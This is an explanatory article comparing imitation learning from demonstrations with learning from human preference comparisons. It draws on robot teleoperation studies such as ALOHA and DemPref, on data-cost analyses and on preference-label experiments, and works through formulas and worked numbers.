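# Where imitation learning outperforms learning from human preference comparisons

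## Demonstrations and comparisons as two ways to teach a machine

Imitation learning and learning from preference comparisons are two families of methods for training a machine on a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. In imitation learning, people perform the task, and a computer fits a policy to recordings of them so that the policy acts as they did. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions or, in a language model, prompts to text. In learning from comparisons, people judge which of two attempts is better, and training shifts the policy towards the kind of attempt they preferred.

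Comparisons became a standard stage in training language-model assistants, largely because judging an answer seemed easier than writing one. Which is easier depends on the task. A person may place a cup on a shelf without thinking but struggle to say which of two robot clips shows the better placement. Even where judging is easy, a demonstration may take less effort to collect than the comparisons needed to replace it. Researchers have found both situations in robot manipulation, driving, human-like play and motion, and long texts, though each field also has evidence in favor of comparisons.

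### Learning from demonstrations

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to put a cup on a shelf. A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, with the observation and the action at each step. The person can push the arm through the motion by hand or steer it in real time with a controller. The second method, called teleoperation, produces the recording as a by-product. The observations include camera images, joint positions and the state of the gripper, which *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists for tasks of this kind. The actions are commands to the arm, such as the joint velocities in the running example of *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025). If the computer logs ten steps a second and the task takes fifteen seconds, one demonstration contains 150 pairs of observation and action. The whole sequence is called a trajectory, and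 a short piece of it is called a segment or clip.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats these pairs as ordinary training examples: given the observation, predict what the person did. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) reduces it to collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy, choosing a loss function and adjusting the policy's parameters until the loss is low. The usual loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action:

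$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ an observation, $a$ the action the person took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. The loss on a step is 0.69 if the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of one half, and 3.0 if it gives it one in twenty. For continuous actions such as joint velocities, many systems instead use the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, gives both versions. The same scheme applies to language models, where the observation is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and a demonstration is an answer that a person wrote. Language-model researchers call this form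 of behaviour cloning supervised fine-tuning.

The arm doesn't have to move during training, because computing the loss requires neither an attempt by the machine nor a judge. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* describes a low loss as a surrogate for the success rate, but it doesn't guarantee a high one. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a slightly misaligned grasp can bring the arm to observations that no demonstration covered, where another error is even more likely. This is called compounding error. A cloned policy also reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes.

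Inverse reinforcement learning also uses demonstrations, but it fits a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is nearly optimal, and then trains a policy on that function. A result in favour of demonstrations therefore does not always support behavioural cloning.

### Learning from comparisons

In a preference comparison, a person states which of two outputs or trajectories is better. Much later work follows a procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). For the cup, it would work as follows.

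1. The current policy, which at first moves the arm more or less at random, makes several attempts. Each run of the policy in the world or in a simulator is a rollout, and the computer picks two segments from these rollouts.
2. A person watches both clips and states which is better. In the 2017 experiments the clips lasted one to two seconds, and the person could also call them equal or impossible to compare.
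3. Supervised learning fits a reward model, a network that gives a score to an output or trajectory, to all the answers collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its trajectories earn higher scores, and the loop starts again with the improved policy.

Scores and answers need a link, because people say "the left one" and the reward model outputs a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies it. If $R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the reward model's scores over the steps of segment $\sigma$, the probability that a person prefers the first segment to the second is

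$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^1)}{\exp R(\sigma^1) + \exp R(\sigma^2)}$$

If two segments have total scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. With scores of 4 and 1, the chance is 95 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both does not change it. The reward model's loss is the negative log-probability of the answer the person gave. This is the same as the cloning loss, with the person's judgement in place of an action. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that one in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent however far apart the scores are.

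Contractors answered several hundred to several thousand queries per task, averaging three to five seconds on each, for a total of half an hour to five hours of work. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method was meant for behaviour like this, which people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, because a nonhuman body with many joints is hard to control by hand.

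However, each answer carries little information. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, whereas the fifteen-second demonstration supplies an action for each of its 150 observations. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) makes this its main criticism of comparisons in robotics, because the learner must recover a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers. The paper also acknowledges that good demonstrations of robot tasks are hard to get, so its method starts with a few demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons.

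Comparisons also work best when they cover the current policy's behaviour. Data produced by the policy now in training, rather than by a person or an older policy, are called on-policy data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists the need for them as one of the two main difficulties of preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collection. A reward model fitted to clips of an arm that cannot yet find the cup is a poor guide to an arm that grips it and sets it down askew. The method therefore loops, generating new rollouts for people to compare as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers throughout training improved the results and stopped the policy from settling on behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

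### Why comparisons became standard for assistants

The case for comparisons rests on the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one, now often called the generator–verifier gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A person can mark down spilled tea without knowing which movement spilled it, because the learning algorithm has to work that out. The paper makes an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can take as much work as producing one. For language models, the argument was that raters who could not write an excellent answer could still pick the better of two. A model trained on their choices might therefore come to write better than they do, while a model trained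 on their own answers would inherit their limits. *Llama 2* (2023) makes this argument. Many of the Meta researchers who worked on it had at first preferred written answers for their denser signal. They came to think that imitation also copies the annotators' worst writing and cannot exceed their best, and that people can usefully compare texts "beyond their own writing competencies". Their evidence was that the poorest answers disappeared over successive versions of the model, which is good evidence that comparisons helped but does not show as clearly why they did.

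Training on comparisons usually still starts with demonstrations. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence: supervised fine-tuning on written answers, then fitting a reward model to comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model, with a penalty for straying far from the fine-tuned version. In *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), models trained on preferences alone did poorly at school mathematics. Training on demonstrations first, with less than a tenth of the data budget, improved results by 15 to 20 per cent.

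### Judgments of other kinds

A person can judge the arm without comparing attempts, using a success label that records whether the cup ended up on the shelf or a score that rates one attempt on a scale. A ranking orders several attempts. In an intervention, the person stops the arm or takes over the controls when something goes wrong. If the person then finishes the job, the log also contains a short demonstration.

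The distinctions between kinds of human feedback matter when a method fails, because evidence against pairwise comparisons is not necessarily evidence against human judgment. If the cup falls to the floor in two clips, a person may still have a sound preference between them. The reward model will learn that one fall was better than the other, but the comparison does not record that both were failures. A success label would record that, but not differences in style. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) shows theoretically that training on rankings can fail to improve a model, or can make it worse, even with unlimited fresh comparisons. The paper focuses on reasoning tasks and allows that ordinary instruction-following may be unaffected.

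One piece of human work can count as several kinds of data. If a user corrects a model's draft, the corrected text is a demonstration, and the draft and correction together are a comparison in which the correction is preferred. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses both readings and a third, in which the edits reveal a cost to minimise. It finds that the best choice depends on the data and on how simple the cost is.

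Judges also disagree, which makes their comparisons less reliable. Rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same answer. Two people tossing coins to choose between pairs of clips would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic such as kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two answers are equally common, 70 per cent raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.4.

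### What "outperforms" can mean

Whether demonstrations or comparisons work better can depend on whether the two methods are tested at equal human hours, equal money or equal risk. Few studies hold all three equal, and many hold none equal because they count examples instead.

The number of examples is a poor measure of the human time spent teaching a machine. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that, in simulations with artificial users, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. The demonstration saved between 10 and 25 answers. If each answer took the three to five seconds that Christiano's contractors needed, the demonstration saved about half a minute to two minutes of work, and one that took longer to record would waste time overall. This estimate is rough because the clips in the two studies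 differ, but a comparison of the two methods clearly has to account for how long a demonstration takes relative to an answer.

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) first found how much of each kind of feedback, used alone, their algorithm needed to do moderately well. They then mixed the kinds in proportion to those amounts. Demonstrations alone did best on two of four simulated tasks, and mixtures did best on the other two, though they call these results mixed and noisy. A program supplied all the feedback, and the demonstrations came from an agent already trained on the true reward. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the kinds of feedback at equal human effort, and it assumes an unusually skilled demonstrator.

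The most direct evidence on cost comes from Raghavendra and colleagues, who split budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples between written answers and comparisons in different proportions, on four text tasks. Written answers alone did best below about 1,000 examples. Above that, mixtures did best, often with more comparisons than written answers. The main experiments priced both kinds equally, which is not far from the prices they cite for human work on short texts. Those were 50 cents to a dollar for a written answer and 67 cents for a comparison. When they varied the prices, written answers kept their advantage in larger budgets only if they were much cheaper than comparisons. The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and some of the data were synthetic. Training also used a fixed set of comparisons and no reward model, so preference learning might do better with a reward model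 and newly collected comparisons.

Training on text in a laboratory carries little risk, but a robot arm can break objects while it learns. Behavior cloning doesn't run the policy until someone tests the result, whereas the comparison loop has to run it while it is still bad. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from pairs taken from an existing log. Using logged pairs removes the danger but gives up on-policy data.

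The test can also favour one method. For summaries and helpfulness, Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, choose between each output and a reference answer, which resembles how models are trained on preference comparisons. On the mathematics problems, which were graded against a fixed answer, even the best mixture of demonstrations and comparisons gave only a modest gain over demonstrations alone.

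## Robot manipulation learned from teleoperation

People usually teach a robot arm a new skill by operating the arm themselves and recording the demonstrations. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard practice for each new task as collecting hundreds of good demonstrations, mostly by teleoperation, and fine-tuning a general-purpose robot model on them. Bıyık studies comparisons and other lighter kinds of feedback, so this account comes from a critic of the practice.

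### The ALOHA rig

One example is ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation rig that several later projects have built on. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built it for less than $20,000 from off-the-shelf robots and 3D-printed parts. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy every joint angle. Four webcams film the scene, two of them mounted on the followers' wrists. The computer saves the four images and the joint positions of all four arms 50 times a second.

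The followers' positions and the images are the observations, and the leaders' positions are the actions. Each action is a list of 14 numbers, for six joints and a gripper on each side. The leader's position also records how hard the operator meant to press on something. If a lid stops the follower's gripper, the leader keeps moving, and the follower's motors push harder as the gap widens.

One operator recorded 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks and 100 for a sixth. Each demonstration lasted 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 steps. Collecting the resulting 10 to 20 minutes of data per task took 30 to 60 minutes, because the operator had to reset the objects and sometimes made mistakes. Training a policy from scratch took about five hours on one graphics card.

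In 25 trials per task, the robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time at slotting a battery into a remote control, 92 per cent at putting a shoe on a mannequin's foot and fastening it, 88 per cent at opening a resealable bag, 84 per cent at taking the lid off a condiment cup and 64 per cent at hanging a piece of tape on a box. It threaded a velcro cable tie only 20 per cent of the time, even with twice the demonstrations, partly because the black tie was hard to see against the black background. The strongest earlier imitation method completed none of the six tasks. These figures come from one training run per task, with the objects always starting along the same 15-centimetre line, so they are weak evidence of how well the robot would work in someone's kitchen.

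### Why small errors grow

Zhao and colleagues blame the failure of the earlier methods largely on compounding error. A simple calculation shows why it is so damaging. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrations cover. Suppose also that the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and ruins every step from then on. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and it costs the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. Adding these up gives

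$$\text{expected ruined steps} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The classical bound for behaviour cloning, $\varepsilon T^2$, has the same form, so the number of steps lost can grow with the square of the task's length. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, ALOHA loses at most about 13 steps on average in a ten-second task ($T = 500$), and up to 1,250 of 5,000 steps in a task ten times as long. The bound assumes that the robot never recovers from a mistake, but a robot that misses a cup can often reach for it again.

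ALOHA addressed this problem by making fewer decisions. Instead of choosing one action at a time, the policy predicts the next $k$ actions as a block from its current view of the scene. With blocks of 100, a 500-step task takes five decisions. The bound would shrink almost a hundredfold if a whole block were no more likely to go wrong than a single action, but would not improve if a block were a hundred times as likely to go wrong. In four simulated settings, the average success rate rose from 1 per cent with single actions to 44 per cent with blocks of 100. It fell slightly with longer blocks, during which the arm moves for several seconds without new observations. Two of the older methods also improved when they predicted blocks.

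Predicting actions in blocks also helps with pauses. If the operator paused before a difficult grasp, a policy that predicts one action from the current image may learn to stay still at that point. If it does, the image stays the same and the robot stays still indefinitely. A block can contain both the pause and the movement after it.

People also perform the same movement differently each time, and a policy that averages two good ways of grasping an object may produce one that fails. ALOHA's policy therefore learns a range of possible action sequences. When Zhao and colleagues removed this feature, success in simulation fell from 35 to 2 per cent with human demonstrations but hardly changed with scripted ones. Human inconsistency still hurt the full method, which passed a cube between the arms in 86 per cent of trials with scripted data but only 50 per cent with human data.

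A more direct remedy for compounding error is to collect data in the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to. In DAgger, the policy runs and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. If the policy then errs no more often in those situations than elsewhere, and can recover from a mistake within $u$ steps, the expected loss is at most about $u\varepsilon T$, which grows linearly with the task's length. With recovery within one second ($u = 50$), the expected loss on the 5,000-step task is at most about 25 steps instead of 1,250.

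Zhao and colleagues didn't use DAgger, because supplying expert actions through a teleoperation rig is slow and unnatural. Interventions, in which the person takes over and steers the robot back, are easier. *RaC* (2025) proposes collecting more of these recoveries and corrections for long tasks. Bıyık complains that many methods learn too little from interventions, for example by attaching the same penalty to each one and ignoring what the person did instead.

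### From fifty demonstrations to thousands

The 2023 tasks were short and their starting positions barely varied. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) tested the same approach at Google DeepMind on tasks such as hanging up a shirt and tying a shoelace. Thirty-five operators, working from written instructions without a researcher present, recorded more than 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks on ten robots over eight months. The policy was larger and predicted 50 actions at a time, or one second of movement. It used diffusion, which starts with random numbers and removes the noise in repeated passes until a plausible movement remains.

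The robots hung up a shirt in 75 per cent of 20 trials when it started flat and in 70 per cent when it started crumpled or turned. They tied a shoelace 70 per cent of the time when it was neatly arranged and 40 per cent when it was messy. They replaced a robot's finger, a job with millimetre tolerances, in 75 per cent of trials, seated all three gears in a mechanism in 40 per cent, and stacked a bowl, a cup and a fork in 25 per cent. Each task had between about 3,200 and 8,700 demonstrations.

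To see how success grows with data, the researchers retrained a smaller version of the shirt policy on random portions of the demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Success, flat shirt | Success, crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | 30% | 0% |
| 4,329 | 85% | 20% |
| 6,493 | 75% | 70% |
| 8,658 | 75% | 70% |

With 20 trials, a measured rate of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, so the drop from 85 to 75 per cent could easily be chance. The rise from 20 to 70 per cent for the crumpled shirt is too large to dismiss as chance. The flat shirt needed around 4,000 demonstrations and the crumpled one around 6,000, and adding more did not improve results for either. The crumpled shirt seems to have needed the extra demonstrations because its starting position varied more.

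The quality of the data mattered as well as its quantity. Shorter recordings tended to contain fewer mistakes, so the researchers kept only the shorter half of the smallest portion in the table. Success on the flat shirt rose from 30 to 55 per cent. When they kept only the shortest quarter, 541 mostly flawless recordings, success fell to 40 per cent. With 20 trials, differences of this size could be due to chance, and the quantity of data changed along with its quality. But flawless recordings also contain few recoveries, the part of a demonstration that protects a policy against compounding error. When a shirt fell off the hanger, robots trained on the full data sometimes picked it up and hung it again.

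*RaC* converts these numbers to hours by assuming one minute per demonstration, which would make the 5,345 flat-shirt recordings 89 hours of data. That is probably too high, because half of the shirt recordings in a sample lasted less than 29 seconds. At 30 seconds each, the recordings would total about 45 hours, which is still a lot of work to teach a robot one household chore that it fails a quarter of the time.

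In the original ALOHA sessions, each hour of recorded data took about three hours of an operator's time. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, that is roughly $60 of labour per recorded hour, excluding the cost of the robots and the people who repair them.

### Cheaper recordings

Since 2025, some companies have collected far more data than 26,000 demonstrations. Generalist, a robotics company, reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Producing 10,000 hours a week would take 250 people each recording for 40 hours. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a robot model from Xiaomi that uses more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories.

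Generalist used its collection to measure how errors fall with data. After further training on a particular task, the model's error in predicting the next action followed a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the number of trajectories used in pretraining, the general training before any particular task, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the measurements. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, each doubling of the data would cut the error by 7 per cent. A company can use such a law to estimate how much data it has to buy to reach a given error, but a robot can predict actions well and still drop objects. Generalist therefore also ran blind tests on real robots, in which more pretraining raised success rates when the model had only 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99 per cent in some cases, still required more than 550 hours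 of task data.

Generalist claimed in April 2026 that its next model, GEN-1, needed only about one hour of robot data per task. On the three tasks with published comparisons (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), a model without pretraining succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on average, GEN-0 in 64 per cent and GEN-1 in 99 per cent. The pretraining data, by then over half a million hours, included no robot data and came from cheap devices that people wore while they worked.

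Generalist ran all of these tests on its own product, and the results don't come from imitation alone. GEN-1 also learned from its own experience by reinforcement learning, and Generalist lists "multimodal human guidance" among the ingredients without defining it. The company says that some tasks fell short of 99 per cent. The difference between 19 and 64 per cent is therefore better evidence for large-scale imitation than the final increase to 99.

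Besides costing less, recordings of people wearing sensors can capture work done at normal speed. Teleoperators tend to move slowly because they can't feel what the gripper touches and sometimes can't see it well. In *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025), ALOHA operators moved slowly on purpose to improve precision, and the researchers then had to halve the data rate to 25 steps a second because tiny variations in the joint readings made the policy unstable. The drawback of recording people is that a human hand differs from a gripper, so the model has to convert hand movements into gripper movements.

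Generalist's latest model suggests that robots can learn tasks from very little demonstration data. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), the company reports showing the model a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, often recorded with a pair of handheld grippers and no robot. Without further training, the robot then performed the task in 59 per cent of attempts, averaged over ten tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised this to 83 per cent. ALOHA also needed about 50 demonstrations in 2023, but its policy was trained from scratch, and the demonstrations had to be recorded on the same robot that would use them. Generalist calls its tasks simple and short, and skills learned from a single example are more brittle than trained ones.

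Other developers are turning to human recordings. NVIDIA describes the training data for its GR00T N1 model as a pyramid, with web data and human videos at the base, synthetic data in the middle and a small amount of real robot data at the top. *HuGe* (2026) applies first-person human data to humanoid robots. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has studied how skills in human videos begin to transfer to robots as models grow. It has also trained its models by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. *π0.7* (2026) presents the company's latest general model and claims that it matches versions specialised for single tasks and can fold laundry on a robot that none of its laundry data came from.

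### What the same hour would buy in comparisons

Comparisons play a small part in these training reports, which may be because demonstrations provide more data in the same time. In ALOHA, collecting 50 demonstrations of a task lasting 8 to 14 seconds took 30 to 60 minutes. Watching two complete attempts takes 16 to 28 seconds, so one person could make roughly 65 to 225 comparisons in that time, each providing at most one bit of information. The demonstrations contain 20,000 to 35,000 recorded actions, though this count overstates the difference because neighbouring actions are almost identical and much of the detail doesn't matter to the task.

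The calculation assumes an operator who can control the robot. The main study with contrary evidence involved people who couldn't easily control one.

### The DemPref user study

DemPref, described earlier, starts with demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons. Palan and colleagues tested it with 15 people, six of whom had some experience of robotics. Participants had to teach a seven-jointed Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. They controlled the arm's hand from a keyboard, after some time to practise.

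Each participant trained the robot with two systems, in an order that varied between participants. One system learned from five demonstrations. The other learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons that it selected to be as informative as possible. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both systems learned about equally well from a simulated user. Each system inferred a reward function, and reinforcement learning in simulation then produced a policy from it. The participant then watched the real arm make three attempts in a slightly different setting.

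Participants favoured the mixed system when asked which robot did the task better and which system they would rather use again ($p = 0.02$ for each question). Many had struggled with the controls. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot", and another found the demonstration system difficult for someone who wasn't "kinetically gifted". Yet they did not rate the mixed system as significantly easier to use ($p = 0.297$). Its software took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, so participants waited about 11 minutes in total for all 15, and one found the comparison questions tricky to understand.

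The robots that learned from demonstrations alone did surprisingly badly, and in many cases made no attempt to reach the goal. The researchers traced several of these failures to the reward function, which put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot in the new setting, staying away from it earned more reward than reaching the goal. They thought better-chosen features and more varied training settings would probably have fixed this.

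### Demonstrations or a poor interface?

The study is good evidence that four further keyboard demonstrations are less useful than 15 well-chosen comparisons, but much weaker evidence against demonstrations in general. Nobody in the study trained a robot from comparisons alone, and the preferred system still began with a demonstration. The losing system used inverse reinforcement learning, with a reward function built from a few features, rather than copying actions as ALOHA does. We therefore can't infer from its failure with the block how a cloned policy would have done, although five demonstrations would have been very few for training one.

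The interface probably explains much of the participants' trouble. In the ALOHA project, Zhao and colleagues asked six graduate students who had never used the rig to thread a cable tie and separate two plastic cups. After two minutes of practice, they threaded the tie in 20 seconds on average, a much harder task than reaching past a block. When the researchers slowed the controls from 50 updates a second to 5, threading the tie took 33 seconds instead of 20, and separating the cups took 16 instead of 10. With the same arms and people, the slower controls made the work take 62 per cent longer. The researchers also found leader arms better than a handheld virtual-reality controller for precise work, though they did not measure this formally.

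But a better interface wouldn't fix every problem with demonstrations. When Palan and colleagues simulated the same arm, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of demonstrations on this arm, but a planning program, rather than a person at a keyboard, had produced the demonstrations. An arm with many joints can evidently yield misleading demonstrations even without a clumsy operator, at least for a method that infers a reward from them. A person may also demonstrate something other than what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people take or avoid risks in ways that don't serve their own goals, and leader arms would record those habits faithfully.

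The study's comparisons also suffered from a poor interface. Bıyık and colleagues later changed how the software chose its questions to also account for how sure a person was likely to be of the answer. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the Fetch arm, participants found the new questions significantly easier. The same paper proves that, under its assumptions, demonstrations should come before comparisons, because the software can aim each comparison at what the robot still doesn't know, while a demonstration shows whatever the person happens to do. The theorem therefore supports using both methods.

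### Demonstrations from ordinary users

Bıyık's case against relying on expert demonstrations is strongest outside the laboratory. DeepMind could hire 35 operators for eight months, but someone who wants a home robot to put the dishes away won't record hundreds of teleoperated examples. Recording them is slow and expensive, and it takes equipment and skill that most people lack but don't need in order to choose the better of two attempts by the robot.

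In *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans* (2025), a summary of the same line of research, Bıyık concedes that comparisons are still "data-hungry" and that a user may not have the patience to answer so many questions. Spoken feedback can be quicker, because a person who tells the robot to cut larger slices has to watch only one clip and also explains what was wrong with it. Bıyık reports that learning from such feedback took almost half the time of learning from comparisons.

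Making demonstrations easier is another answer to the same problem. If GEN-1.5's results hold up outside the company, a user could pick up two grippers and, in a few seconds, show the robot what to do. However, its 59 per cent success rate is too low for most chores, and the ability depends on an enormous collection of training data. Physical Intelligence has tried spoken instruction. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company's π0.7 model failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own but succeeded when a person talked it through each step, and the company can use such sessions as training data in place of teleoperation. Both approaches free the user from operating the arm, which Palan's participants found hard.

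## What people can tell from pairs of robot clips

A person can choose the better of two attempts without the skill at the controls that Palan's participants lacked, but they have to see a difference between the two attempts. In some tasks the difference is obvious within a second or two. In others, human judges have disagreed with the task's scoring rule more often than not.

### A backflip from 900 answers

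The comparison method became known through a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg that moves in a vertical plane. It learned to flip and land upright from about 900 human comparisons.

Nobody could easily have demonstrated the backflip, because even a gymnast's movements do not transfer to a body with one leg and no arms. Simulated humanoids have since learned backflips from motion-capture recordings of people. Judging the robot's attempts was much easier, because a clip of a second or two is long enough to show a rotation, and a half-finished flip looks better than a hop. A person could therefore give useful answers long before the robot succeeded.

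The researchers also measured how much worse human answers were than perfect ones. On eight standard simulated robot tasks that already had a programmed reward, they had a program, called a scripted teacher, pick the clip with the higher total reward. Its answers are called synthetic labels. With 700 synthetic labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the programmed reward. With 700 human answers, it usually did slightly worse. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On Atari games, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels.

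On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant learned clearly better from human answers than from synthetic ones. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently helped it learn. The programmed reward also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but this was less useful than the people's judgments.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are less useful when the policy never does anything worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, therefore started their agents with human demonstrations and then collected comparisons. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and exceeded human scores in two. Agents trained on comparisons alone made almost no progress in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct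 moves before scoring. Demonstrations took the agent to parts of the game it would rarely have reached by chance.

Combining the two is not always simple. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, first trained a reward model on 50 demonstrations of a simulated arm pressing a button, then continued training it on comparisons. The resulting policy stalled at 20 per cent success. The switch from one loss function to the other had reduced the model's gradients almost to zero, so it stopped learning. They then froze the reward learned from demonstrations, $r^0$, and trained only a correction, $r'$, on the comparisons:

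$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a)$$

With this change, success reached 100 per cent. The starting reward doesn't have to come from demonstrations. On most of the simulated arm tasks, a rough hand-written rule based on distances worked better than a reward learned from demonstrations, as did a reward function written by GPT-5. Demonstrations gave the best starting reward when the policy had to work from camera images. A trained agent supplied the demonstrations and a program supplied the comparisons, so these results are about the algorithm and don't show how well people would do either job.

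### A simulated hand turning a pen

The Adroit benchmark includes a harder task for human judges, in which a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. Unlike Hopper's backflip, this task comes with recordings of it done well. Zhou and Biyik (2026) say in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that the recordings came from a human operator and an expert-level policy.

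The human labels most often used with this task come from *Preference Transformer* (2023), a study of how to model human preferences, and cover 100 pairs of 100-step clips. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues describe that study's labels as small batches of expert feedback and note that they often disagreed with synthetic labels. Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement and found that the human answers contradicted the programmed reward in 60 per cent of cases on the pen-human dataset and 55 per cent on pen-cloned.

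Policies trained on these labels nevertheless did well in some cases. Yang and colleagues compared their own method with two earlier ones, DPPO and LiRE, on both pen datasets and on a button-pressing task with 200 human-labelled pairs:

| Task | DPPO | LiRE | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-human (score) | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
| Pen-cloned (score) | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Button pressing (success) | 50.4% | 70.0% | 71.2% |

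The pen scores appear to use the benchmark's usual scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's low scores to the fact that it needs the same clip to appear in several comparisons, which may not happen in a fixed set of labels.

The comparison does not include behaviour cloning, so it cannot show whether the preference labels added anything to the recordings. There is some reason to doubt that they added much. The basic version of Yang and colleagues' method performed poorly on the pen task, and they had to add a behaviour-cloning term, so their best result there comes partly from imitation.

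### Guesswork or another standard?

Yang and colleagues call the contradictions noise and blame them for limiting their method's performance on the pen. But random errors should not produce a rate above 50 per cent, because people who guess on a fraction $q$ of the pairs and follow the programmed reward on the rest contradict it on $q/2$ of all pairs. A higher rate suggests that they were consistently judging by something else.

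The samples are too small to settle whether people were guessing. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so guessing could plausibly produce 55 per cent. It would produce 60 per cent or more about three times in a hundred. If each dataset had its own 100 pairs, the two together would contain 115 contradictions in 200, and guessing would produce at least that many about twice in a hundred. This is mild evidence against guessing, and it would disappear if the real rates were a few points lower.

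A careful person could disagree with the programmed reward. Suppose the hand in one clip holds the pen near the target for the first 60 steps and then lets it slip, while in the other it fumbles for 60 steps and then holds the pen in place for the last 40. If the reward is one point for each step near the target, the first clip scores 60 and the second scores 40. Someone who thinks the task is to get the pen into position would choose the second. Such a choice would count as a labelling error, even if everyone who watched the clips made it.

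The policies' scores might seem to support this reading. Every preference method that Yang and colleagues tested on a four-legged robot got much worse as the noise in the synthetic labels approached 50 per cent. But on the pen task, two methods scored 70 or more with labels that contradicted the reward even more often. Perhaps those labels reflected a sensible standard that the programmed reward missed.

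However, high scores on the pen are poor evidence that the labels helped. Algorithms that learn from a fixed log stay close to the recorded actions, so if the recordings are good, the policy can do well even with a wrong reward. Researchers call this the survival instinct. It is a known problem with D4RL, the collection of datasets that includes the pen recordings, and Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on other datasets to avoid it.

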